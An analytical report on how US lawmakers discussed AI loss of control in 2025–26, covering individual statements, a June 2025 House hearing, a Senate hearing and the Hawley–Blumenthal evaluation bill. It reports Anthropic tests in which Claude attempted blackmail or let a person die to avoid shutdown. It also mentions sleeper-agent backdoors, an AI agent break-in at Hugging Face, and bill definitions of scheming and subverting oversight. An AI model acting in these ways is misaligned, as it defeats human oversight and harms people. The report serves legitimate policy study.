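| Marjorie Taylor Greene | June 2025 | States' rights, with a reference to loss of control | Doubtful |
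| Chris Murphy | June 2025 | Jobs and spiritual effects | Doubtful |
| Josh Hawley | September 2025 | Human dignity | Doubtful |

Sherman, a California Democrat, has been worried the longest. In 2005 he told graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that engineers were "roughly three decades away from creating a self-aware computer" far more intelligent than people. In *Engineered Intelligence*, a statement to the House science committee, Sherman (2019) called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by computer or genetic engineering, "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons." He said the Neanderthals were the last species to meet a more intelligent newcomer, and that they fared badly.

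Sherman is also the member who most clearly credits the advocates. His office's web page about his bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, says that the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises the risk and that he developed the bill in consultation with Soares, the book's co-author. However, Sherman had already been moving towards the legislation the page recommends. The bill would fund research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology on detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems.

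Soares's influence on what the bill asks for is harder to see. In 2019 Sherman was already urging the Pentagon's research agency to build useful computers "while avoiding self-awareness, or at least ambition." The bill does not include the international halt that Soares wants, and Sherman says on his page that a pause is unlikely. He worries about a machine becoming self-aware, whereas MIRI's argument requires only a very capable system with the wrong goal. The advocates seem to have encouraged a concern Sherman already had and helped him write a bill.

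Lieu, another California Democrat, wrote in The New York Times in January 2023 that he was "freaked out by AI", but the risks mentioned in his office's summary are self-driving vehicles and facial recognition (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023). Later that year he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. In August he told a Rotary club that AI came in three "buckets", the most extreme being "AI that can destroy the world", and gave the Defense Department's automated weapons as an example (Beverly Hills Courier, *Rep Lieu Sounds AI Warning Bell in BH Rotary Speech*, 2023).

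Lieu used the same phrase in a TEDx talk in Los Angeles in November 2025, again as the first of three kinds of danger. He had been using that classification for over two years. According to his office's *REP LIEU TEDX TALK* (2025), he called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible. He compared the situation to the 1930s, when more than 100 people died from medicine containing antifreeze before the US set up modern drug regulation.

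Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies, was also early to voice concern. While serving on the 24-member House AI task force of 2024, he discussed the possibility of a rogue superintelligence with ARLnow, a local news site. He compared it to Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and said, "We have to treat it as real." He sometimes felt that his role on the task force was "making sure we don't forget about the existential risks."

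In July 2023, two years before he and Hawley introduced their testing bill, Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, warned at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing about an intelligent device that could run out of control and replicate itself. At another Senate hearing, in September 2024, he said that AI as smart as people would be "capable of deceiving us, manipulating us, and concealing facts from us", and imagined it having "a mind of its own" in war. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the 2024 remark.

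*What Washington Says About AGI* describes Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as the member who understands AI safety best. Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks at the particle physics laboratory Fermilab in the 1990s. But the quote it gives as an example is about "the exponential growth of AI capabilities", which a person can believe in without expecting extinction. Foster's visit to the Center for AI Policy's exhibition in February 2025 does not show that advocacy prompted his interest, because he had been following the subject for decades.

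Foster, Lieu and Beyer all have technical training, so they may have reached their views on their own. Their knowledge of the technology is a plausible alternative to persuasion by advocates as an explanation, though three people are too few to show that such knowledge causes concern.

### New voices in 2025

Of the nine members, Sanders seems the most likely to have newly taken up the concern. In the summer of 2025 he said that "very, very knowledgeable people", one of whom he had spoken to that day, feared "that human beings will not be able to control the technology". He called this "kind of the doomsday scenario". The statement, which the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website also reproduces, is plainly about loss of control, but Sanders was reporting experts' fears and had not yet proposed any response.

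For the rest of the year Sanders talked more about economics. In an op-ed on his Senate website, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he asked how people would feed their families if AI and robots eliminated millions of jobs, and whether the technology would give more power to the "Oligarchs" who control it. On CNN on 28 December he again criticised the billionaires developing AI, saying they wanted profit and power (McLaughlin (2025), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders*). Sanders has criticised billionaires throughout his career, and in 2025 he added loss of control over AI to that argument. An advocate could fairly call this progress, though loss of control was not yet the centre of his case.

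In June 2025, during the fight over the moratorium, Greene, a Georgia Republican, said, "I'm not voting for the development of skynet and the rise of the machines." In the same sentence, she objected to "destroying federalism for 10 years". Her complaint was that Washington would take away the states' right to make laws about AI. She may have meant the *Terminator* reference seriously, but she could have voted the same way without it. Greene left Congress in January 2026, so there are no later votes to show whether the fear lasted.

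Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, published an essay on AI that same month. Transformer placed it alongside a warning from Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, who wrote about physical danger as well as wealth, jobs and democracy. The survey classifies Murphy as only "somewhat" concerned with safety and more interested in job losses and spiritual effects. His concern is mostly about how people will live alongside AI rather than whether they will survive it.

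Hawley, a Missouri Republican, is a similarly difficult case. In September 2025 he said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." The survey quotes this beneath its description of him as concerned about safety. Transhumanism aims to improve or surpass human beings through technology, and a Christian conservative can object to it on grounds of human dignity even if every machine does exactly what its makers want. His populism is another explanation for much of what he said that year. His testing bill is better evidence than this speech that he is concerned about loss of control.

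Outside these nine, the largest group of new statements came from a House hearing in June 2025, where Tokuda, Krishnamoorthi, Moran, Neal Dunn and Dusty Johnson raised the dangers of advanced AI.

In 2024, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the House task force, told Politico that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were really that dangerous. He had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Even a modest number of lawmakers newly voicing concern in 2025 was therefore a change of direction.

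### What members gave as their reasons

Sherman, the only one of the nine who named a book, was also the one who needed the least persuading. Sanders mentioned a conversation with an expert but did not name the person. In the statements above, no member credits *AI 2027* or the October Statement on Superintelligence. This is weak evidence that the campaign failed, because politicians seldom explain where they got an argument and may not remember. But it means that usually only the timing of a statement connects it with the campaign, and in 2025 a member could also have been reacting to news about AI itself.

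Sanders's connection to the advocates was clearer in 2026. At his Capitol event that April, Zeng Yi, one of two Chinese experts there, said that he, Max Tegmark and the other Chinese guest, Xue Lan, had all put forward the superintelligence statement (Pekingnology). Zeng added that nobody yet had scientific evidence or a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe. Most of the panelists Sanders invited supported the statement, so the event brought its argument to the Capitol six months after its release in October 2025.

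### Whether the concern lasted

A politician can say something alarming about AI once and never return to it. Most of the nine did return to it in 2026.

Sherman gave another UCLA commencement address in June, 21 years after the first. He complained that Congress still had not dealt with "the existential threat", recommended that the graduates look at the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and called his own bill "the most important legislation that I'll ever introduce" (Office of Rep. Brad Sherman, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, 2026). That month he also proposed a nonbinding congressional endorsement of research on controlling the same list of traits (Sherman, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Beyer discussed existential risk and superintelligence on the podcast Practical AI.

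Sanders went much further than he had in 2025. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders now put loss of control first, saying that the technology was escaping its makers' control. He still criticized the industry's owners, saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs."

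Casar, who is not on the January list, made the extinction argument or something very close to it. In the same announcement, he said that superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", and he later defined superintelligence in an interview as AI too powerful for people to control or turn off (Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*).

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, seems to have changed her emphasis within a few months. At a House roundtable on 16 April 2026, she raised the use of AI in the war with Iran and AI's effects on energy use and the climate (Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). In September she helped introduce the House version of the ban, and she has since said that a pause and a ban should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1" (The Standard). The change may be smaller than it looks,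 since one roundtable doesn't show all of her opinions.

Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, spoke more directly about extinction that day in April, asking whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to fund more safety research. Eric Burlison, one of the survey's seven China-focused members, compared a company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

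These statements show that the concern lasted and spread, but they are poor evidence about the 2025 campaign's effect because so much happened in between. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), Lieu argued that companies should have to be able to shut down their most powerful models. He began with the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and stressed that the model had not been malicious: "It was just trying to finish its homework." In 2023 his example of world-destroying AI had been automated weapons. By August 2026 he was describing a system that pursued an ordinary goal past the limits people had set, which is much closer to what the advocates had long been saying.

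The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, prompted more members to speak in September. Coxon said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Sanders responded that AI's builders "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity" (Common Dreams).

Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September 2026 that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from company staff and included lawmakers who were not often forceful in debates about AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said, "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously." Murphy also called for new rules. Hawley and Blumenthal sent OpenAI separate letters about its agents' behaviour, and Hawley's referred to "AI models going rogue" (IAPP). Hawley's concern about human dignity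 now clearly included a concern about loss of control.

Democrats led the calls for new rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. The resignation of an employee, Coxon, prompted these members to speak out within days. Advocates had been making much the same argument for years, but unlike Coxon, they could not say they had worked on the technology and quit.

### Speech and sponsorship

One commenter on the survey, who had recently started working in politics, warned that what members say differs from what they believe. A member can express concern about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it, because every bill has some flaw to object to. The commenter added that some of the politicians who understand an issue best are also the most beholden to special interests.

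Lieu signed the extinction statement in 2023. In 2024, as co-chair of the House task force, he told Politico that fear of advanced models was not a sufficient basis for a law: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm." This was a reasonable thing for a legislator to ask, but it meant his signature had committed him to very little. There was also a gap between words and action in September 2026, when members were posting about Coxon. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise, a policy group, pointed out at the time that the Senate committee responsible for technology had scheduled no hearings on AI for the next four months.

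Members can voice concern years before they sponsor a related bill. Lieu signed the extinction statement in 2023, but he and Moran introduced their bill requiring shutdown controls only in 2026. Lieu had sponsored other AI bills in 2023, including one to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. Sanders proposed a ban a little over a year after he raised the doomsday scenario. Of the survey's 14 safety-minded members, at least six had put their names to bills on controlling, testing or banning advanced AI by September 2026: Blumenthal, Hawley, Lieu, Moran, Sanders and Sherman.

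The high proportion, six of 14, overstates how well speech predicts sponsorship. Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their bill four months before the survey appeared, and their sponsorship may partly explain why the search found so much to quote. Casar and Ansari were not on the list but sponsored the most drastic bill.

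## Loss of control in congressional hearings

A hearing transcript records what members say when they each have about five minutes to question a witness. It is better evidence than an excerpted quotation because readers can check what the member said just before and after the alarming sentence. But staff draft many of the questions, and asking one commits a member to very little. A hearing can therefore show the second level of uptake, speaking of the argument, but not much above it.

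The House select committee on competition with China held the most relevant hearing of 2025, a 100-minute session on 25 June. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), is subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and most of the discussion kept to that subject. The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, compared AI to the space race and said the country was in a new Cold War. His opening statement covered smuggled chips, stolen research and Chinese surveillance, but not the possibility that people might lose control of AI.

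### The three witnesses

Mark Beall, who represents the AI Policy Network and helped set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the committee that the United States was in two races. The first was for commercial dominance, which he described as ordinary great-power politics with new tools. The second was towards superintelligence. He called it "humanity against time" because Nobel laureates and leading computer scientists were warning that people might lose control of very advanced systems. He said that if any nation built superintelligence under present conditions, the result could be a crisis, particularly if that nation was hostile.

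For the first race, Beall advised blocking China's access to American technology and spreading that technology abroad and at home through "deregulation and acceleration". For the second, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and of weaponisation. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about guardrails that each side could verify.

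The distinction between the two races is useful, but both depend on the same chips, laboratories and researchers, so a country that speeds up to win the first reaches the dangerous stage of the second sooner. Beall's partial answer was that relative speed matters more than absolute speed, so the US could accelerate and keep its lead by slowing China down. That would not give anyone more time to learn how to control superintelligence unless the US used some of its lead to work on the problem. His examples of harm also blurred the argument, because people could ruin electricity grids, create incurable viruses and empty bank accounts by misusing AI. A member could accept all of these dangers without believing that a system might escape its makers' control.

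Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, made the second main argument. In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement". He thought winning was necessary because AI takes on the values of the society that builds it, but not sufficient because people can misuse AI and AI can do things its creators never intended. He expected systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by late 2026 or early 2027.

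As evidence of unintended behaviour, Clark described a test of Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers had it act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that it would soon go offline and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive to preserve itself. Clark said that models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but he stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world.

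Clark concluded that the US could manage this kind of risk at home but not in China. His evidence for the difference was mostly about misuse. DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. A high refusal rate is a safeguard against terrorists, but it is weak evidence that a company could keep control of a model that was trying to preserve itself. Clark's addendum recommended tighter chip export controls, federal testing, faster government adoption of AI and 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. It also cited Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them. Clark argued that developers must be trustworthy because such models are hard to detect, but that difficulty is at least as good a reason for outside inspection.

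The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. He worried that Americans would "take counsel of our fears" and slow down enough for China to overtake them. He suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about the risks, but gave no evidence.

### What the members asked

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, raised loss of control before any witness had spoken. He played a film clip, which he attributed to *The Matrix*, and said it showed the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He described the army as a form of AGI. He then turned to the danger of AI controlled by China, saying that China was determined to lead in AGI and that the result would "inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". He returned to loss of control when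 he said that neither American nor Chinese AI should reach the public "until we know it is safe", and announced that he was working on a bill, the AGI Safety Act.

Krishnamoorthi spent most of his questioning time on DeepSeek and Nvidia's chip sales. He ended by asking about another Anthropic experiment, in which a man named Kyle wanted to replace an AI named Alex. Krishnamoorthi asked whether Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, had chosen to save itself. Clark replied that researchers put models into extreme scenarios and study how the models behave. He answered "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him.

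Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter. He said the idea that his computer could turn on him was disturbing, and asked whether he should worry. Clark told him not to, because American companies do this research and publish it. This was a weak answer, since publishing a fault doesn't fix it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said it could, and that one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to test a single model for such behaviour. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

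Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to the advocates' full argument. She spent most of her time on budget cuts at federal technology agencies and on whether AI companies should help pay for power grids, then turned to something "a bit existential". Beall's testimony, she said, made clear that superintelligence was among the largest existential threats. She added that people were struggling to manage today's models, which were probably the simplest they would ever have to deal with. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with.

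Tokuda asked the most direct question about loss of control, but she had run out of time and nobody answered it at the hearing. She asked for written answers, and Moolenaar agreed. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), which Anthropic submitted on 10 September, does not include an answer to her question. It contains answers to Seth Moulton, who had asked about norms for military AI, and to Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat whose five questions covered DeepSeek, federal testing, export controls, open models and government purchasing.

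Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, gave the best short description of the technical problem. He said that programmers wrote each rule in older software, whereas a modern AI system effectively writes its own, and that such systems would soon do their own research and development, "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He asked how the US could make use of this while keeping China from doing the same. In his clearest warning that day, Clark replied that nobody would want a system that occasionally attempts blackmail to design its own successor.

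Moran also asked Beall what red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall gave an answer that applied to every country, saying that AI systems are "grown" rather than built and that the danger starts when a system at the level of AGI can build its own successors. Moran agreed completely. He said that this red line recalled the days when America established itself as a superpower, and ended with the need to win the race.

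Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members" and that anyone who felt no urgency wasn't paying attention. Transformer ended its quotation there, but in the transcript Johnson goes on to say that, according to Beall, losing the race could trigger a global crisis, and adds, "Okay. I get it. We have got to win." Beall had said that the crisis could come if any nation built superintelligence, so Johnson was using a warning about the race as a reason to win it. He then asked about data centres abroad and whether safety would slow the country down. Clark said that it need not, since airbags and seat belts had helped carmakers sell more cars. Mahnken said that too much attention to safety "absolutely" could.

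Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most dangerous uses of AI. He worried about what adversaries might do with AI, especially in war, and much less about American conduct. Mahnken thought such an agreement was still very far away. Beall said the US should know what it wanted from an agreement on three subjects: missile technology that could upset the nuclear balance, autonomous weapons, and superintelligence. He had just begun discussing the third when Moulton's time ran out.

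Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark said it was too early, because experts first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By his forecast, that would leave Congress perhaps six months to pass a law before the kind of AI he was describing arrived.

### A tally of the 16 members

The transcript lists 16 members as present, eight from each party. This section sorts them only by what they themselves said aloud, including their descriptions of film clips and experiments, so that another reader would get the same result.

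A member counts as raising loss of control if they described an AI system that acts against the people in charge of it or that people cannot control. Fears about what people, including the Chinese army, might do with AI do not count. Members who named superintelligence without describing that danger appear in a separate row. A member counts as raising competition if they discussed China as a rival, chips and export controls, or the energy supply for AI.

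| What the member raised | Republicans | Democrats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, and competition | Dunn, Moran | Krishnamoorthi, Tokuda | 4 |
| Superintelligence as a prize, and competition | None | Torres | 1 |
| Competition only, of these subjects | Hinson, Johnson, LaHood, Moolenaar, Nunn | Brown, Moulton | 7 |
| None of these subjects | None | Carson, Khanna | 2 |
| No recorded remarks | Gimenez | Stanton | 2 |

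Four of the 14 members who spoke raised loss of control, two from each party, and all four also talked about China. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, shared the advocates' expectation of superintelligence but drew the opposite conclusion about policy. He said the first country to reach it would probably become the century's superpower, and he wanted the US to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. André Carson asked about propaganda, and Khanna asked about testing and jobs.

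The count depends heavily on which statements qualify. Transformer picked out seven members because it included Johnson's alarm, Moulton's agreement and Khanna's question about verification. Counting only members who suggested that AI might threaten humanity as a whole would leave at most two, Krishnamoorthi (for his description of the film) and Tokuda. No member or witness at the hearing used the word "extinction".

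The tally can also be used to check the survey in *What Washington Says About AGI*, which lists 21 members, including Krishnamoorthi, Moran and Tokuda but not Dunn or Torres. One remark at a hearing may not be enough to put a member on the list, but Torres was very clear, and the survey may have missed others like him.

### Who supplied the argument

Witness selection shapes a hearing because members and their staff prepare questions for the scheduled witnesses. A committee's majority normally picks most of the witnesses and lets the minority choose at least one. The June panel included one witness whose job was to warn about superintelligence and another whose company had just published experiments on misbehaving models. It included no one who wanted a ban or a pause, and no one who thought the danger was imaginary.

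Tokuda is the only one of the four who credited an advocate, Beall. Moran did not say where his understanding of automated research came from. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn relied on Anthropic's experiments. Krishnamoorthi mentioned a previous meeting with Clark, and Dunn greeted him with "good to see you again". Because the traceable source for these two was an AI company, it is harder to credit extinction-risk advocacy with what they said. Advocates had been making the general argument for years, but a test in which a named product attempts blackmail is much easier to bring up in five minutes of questioning.

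The witnesses only partly explain why legislators discussed loss of control. Krishnamoorthi spoke of a rogue AI army before any witness spoke, and Dunn came with his example already prepared. Moran also stayed interested after the hearing, and in 2026 he and Ted Lieu introduced their bill requiring shutdown controls.

### The Senate hearing on the AI Action Plan

On 10 September, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing on the White House's AI Action Plan. It lasted 103 minutes, almost exactly as long as the June hearing. Fifteen senators attended and 14 spoke. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), is a useful comparison because the plan recommended research on controlling AI.

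A search of the spoken proceedings at the two hearings gives these results:

| Term | House select committee, 25 June | Senate Commerce subcommittee, 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Superintelligence | 5 (Beall 3, Torres 1, Tokuda 1) | 0 |
| "Loss of control" or "lose control" | 4 (Beall 2, Tokuda 2) | 0 |
| Existential | 2 (both Tokuda) | 1 (Ted Cruz) |

Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the full Commerce Committee, called the race with China "existential" to the future of the American economy and "our values". He meant the opposite of what Tokuda had meant by the word, since the danger he saw was that the US might build AI too slowly. He used the occasion to release a legislative framework and announce his SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules.

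The other senators raised many complaints about AI. Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin asked about data centres' water use, and Edward Markey of Massachusetts about electricity bills. Eric Schmitt of Missouri objected to ChatGPT's answers on religion and gender. Gary Peters of Michigan and Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked why the government was buying Grok, a model with a record of antisemitic output. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted protection for songwriters' copyright. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota quoted the columnist David Brooks, who had written that nobody can know whether AI is leading to "heaven or hell", and then raised fraud, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children.

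Two exchanges came close to the subject of losing control of AI. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware asked about biosecurity, and Kratsios said that agencies could test language models for some of the risks, then turned to AI's promise for biology. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked how advanced the science of evaluating AI was. "Certainly not advanced enough," Kratsios said, adding that experts still did not fully know how to evaluate these models. Hickenlooper then moved on to apprenticeships, without asking, as an advocate would have, why companies should release systems that nobody knows how to test.

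The difference from June is partly due to who attended. Kratsios was there to promote a plan that he said took an approach of "responsible boldness" instead of fear. Senators did not have Beall to quote or Clark to question about blackmail. Hawley and Blumenthal, who introduced their testing bill later that month, do not sit on the Commerce Committee. But senators can raise any topic they like, and those on this subcommittee raised topics as varied as offshore wind and fibre-optic cable. If loss of control had been a common worry among them, it would probably have come up at least once in 103 minutes.

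This comparison covers only two hearings, and the one on 10 September, where members did not raise loss of control, involved one subcommittee and one witness. Members had other chances to raise the subject in 2025, including in May, when Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, and on 18 September, when the House Judiciary Committee considered state AI laws.

### How the contest with China changed the argument

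Loss of control got onto the agenda of the June hearing because of the contest with China. Republicans such as Dunn and Moran could discuss AI systems that misbehave without sounding hostile to American industry. Tokuda's question used this framing well. If a Chinese laboratory can lose control of a system that then endangers everyone, a member who cares only about China still has to care about loss of control. This reasoning also weakens the case for simply winning the contest, since an American victory would not prevent a Chinese accident.

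Nobody pursued that point. Discussion of what Congress should do nearly always turned to slowing China down or building more in America. Apart from the pending budget bill, members and witnesses named five bills. One would track advanced chips after their sale, and another would stop China from renting restricted chips through cloud services. A third would bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models, and a fourth concerned the government's own strategy for using AI. Only the fifth, the AGI Safety Act, dealt with keeping AI under human direction, and Krishnamoorthi had not yet introduced it.

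Clark's written answer to Moulton followed the same pattern. Moulton had asked how the US could establish international norms for military AI. Clark recommended, in order, strengthening export controls, partly to preserve America's bargaining position; getting American security agencies to adopt AI faster; and giving the government's testing centre a permanent basis in law. A stronger bargaining position might help the US negotiate an agreement, but Clark did not say what the US should offer China.

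On balance, framing AI as a competition with China got members to listen to the loss-of-control argument, but when they turned to remedies, they focused on the competition instead. Johnson's and Moran's remarks are the best evidence of this, because both men had plainly listened to a warning that applied to every country, yet took it as another reason to stay ahead of China.

Believing that superintelligence was dangerous also did not determine a member's or witness's view of the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was about to vote on. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about the moratorium, and Beall said that Congress would ideally pass federal guardrails together with preemption. Clark also preferred a federal framework, but told Moulton that without one the country should keep the option of acting at state level.

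### A turning point, or a missed chance

The June hearing impressed people who followed the issue closely. Transformer's writer said the lawmakers' awareness would have been "unthinkable just months ago". He thought the interest was more grounded than the burst of attention in spring 2023 and more likely to last, though he acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, called it the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history". That is hard to verify, and Blumenthal had already raised loss of control at a Senate hearing two years earlier. The June 2025 hearing seemed new in that several members of both parties raised the subject even though the hearing was about something else.

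Zvi Mowshowitz, who watched the whole recording, was less enthusiastic in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. He wrote that most of the discussion assumed that what matters is whether democracies "win", often without explaining what winning would mean. He liked Beall's distinction between the two races and thought Tokuda's statement was remarkable, though he found it strange that she asked about two other things first.

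He criticized Clark most sharply, saying that Clark repeatedly "pulled back from the brink". He thought Clark should have said "yes" when Khanna asked about mandatory verification, and should not have tried to reassure Dunn. He also noticed that Clark answered questions about unemployment by asking for more data, even though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly predicted that AI could automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Beall, not Clark, told Khanna that people might become "not just unemployed" but unemployable.

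Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of knowing that the situation was worse than it admitted and of hiding this for strategic reasons. He offered no evidence about motive, and Clark's testimony that day was mixed. Clark volunteered the blackmail test in his opening statement, though the committee had invited him to talk about China, and he gave a date for transformative AI that most members must have found startling. The criticism of his answers to Dunn and Khanna is stronger. Both members were ready to hear that the danger was serious or that the law should change, and Clark, the witness with the most technical authority, advised against worry or haste. His company would also have been subject to the mandatory checks that he called premature.

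Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* presented the hearing to the general public as a debate about whether regulation would let China win. It quoted Krishnamoorthi on Chinese AGI and Beall on the dangers of overregulation, but left out Beall's second race and Tokuda's question, so someone who read only that article would not have known that anyone had discussed losing control of AI.

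### The April 2026 roundtable

Ten months later, on 16 April 2026, members of the House Oversight Committee discussed AI at a roundtable, a less formal setting than a hearing. The account published by Representative Dave Min's office suggests that extinction was again a minority concern.

In June 2025, a witness warned about superintelligence, and several members steered the discussion back to China. At the roundtable, a Republican member, Eli Crane, raised the warning, and the expert who answered him played it down. Crane was questioning the race that Johnson and Moran had wanted to win. By then, ControlAI had been briefing members for months and Anthropic's experiments had been public for almost a year. Either may have prompted his question, or neither may have.

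## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill to evaluate advanced AI

On 29 September 2025, Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938, with Richard Blumenthal as his cosponsor. The bill would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing those models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the full text of the bill, has only five sections, and much of its language about loss of control is in the definitions.

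### The systems and dangers the bill covers

The duties apply to anyone who develops an "advanced artificial intelligence system", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is 100 times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about a twenty-fifth of the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered it, although members and witnesses discussed DeepSeek at length at the June hearing.

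The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a count of operations is easier to observe than a model's abilities, but that better algorithms can produce a dangerous system with less computation. Both chambers would then have to agree to lower the threshold, and they have seldom agreed about AI.

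The programme's first task is to find out how likely a given system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss-of-control scenarios, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", and attempts at any of these.

The bill defines loss of control much more broadly than advocates usually do. Any one of seven kinds of behaviour is enough, including breaking the operators' rules, working beyond the scope they intended, pursuing goals they did not intend, and subverting oversight or shutdown. Only the last of these clearly matches what advocates fear. A chatbot that a user tricks into swearing against its operators' rules would technically meet the definition. The breadth would let the department record early warnings such as Anthropic's blackmail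 test, but the bill doesn't require it to grade incidents by severity, so trivial faults could easily obscure serious ones.

Scheming, a term from technical AI safety research, means an AI system's attempts to deceive its designers or operators. The bill's examples are a system hiding its true capabilities and objectives, and a system trying to subvert oversight or shutdown.

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that meets three conditions, or that someone could easily modify to meet them. The system can work on its own for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, can match or exceed people's mental performance in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control. Because the second condition only requires matching people, the definition covers much of what researchers would call AGI. The third condition ends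 with the words "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". It's unclear whether the government would have to demonstrate those risks or whether the drafters assumed that any such system poses them.

### From a training run to a lawful release

Suppose that the bill has become law and an American company plans a model that will take 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

1. The company becomes a covered developer. The definition includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which suggests that its duties begin before training does. But an advanced system is one that "was trained" above the threshold, so the company could argue that it owes nothing until the run has passed 10^26. The bill does not resolve this, or explain whether computation spent on later fine-tuning counts.

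2. The company joins the programme. The department has 90 days after enactment to set it up, while the company's duties have no delayed start. For up to three months the company might therefore have to join a programme that does not exist, and nobody could tell it whether it was free to release a model in the meantime. The bill requires companies to "participate" without defining participation, and it tells the department to "offer" testing, an odd verb for something compulsory.

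3. The company hands over whatever the department requests for the programme. This can include the model's code, training data, weights, interface and detailed information about its design. The bill does not limit the number of requests or give a timetable for answering them. It also has no clause protecting trade secrets, although the weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns and a second copy gives thieves a second target.

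4. The department tests the model. Its red teams, which attack a system to find weaknesses, must be about as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. Their methods must match or exceed the tricks that people are likely to use in the real world to get round a model's safeguards. Outside assessors take part where feasible. The company then receives a formal report on the risks, but the department has no deadline for producing it.

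5. The company releases the model. It may do so if it is participating and has supplied what the department asked for. There is no pass mark, so it could receive an alarming report and lawfully put the model on sale the next day. Release includes publishing an open-source model and any other access outside the company's custody. It does not include use by the company's own staff.

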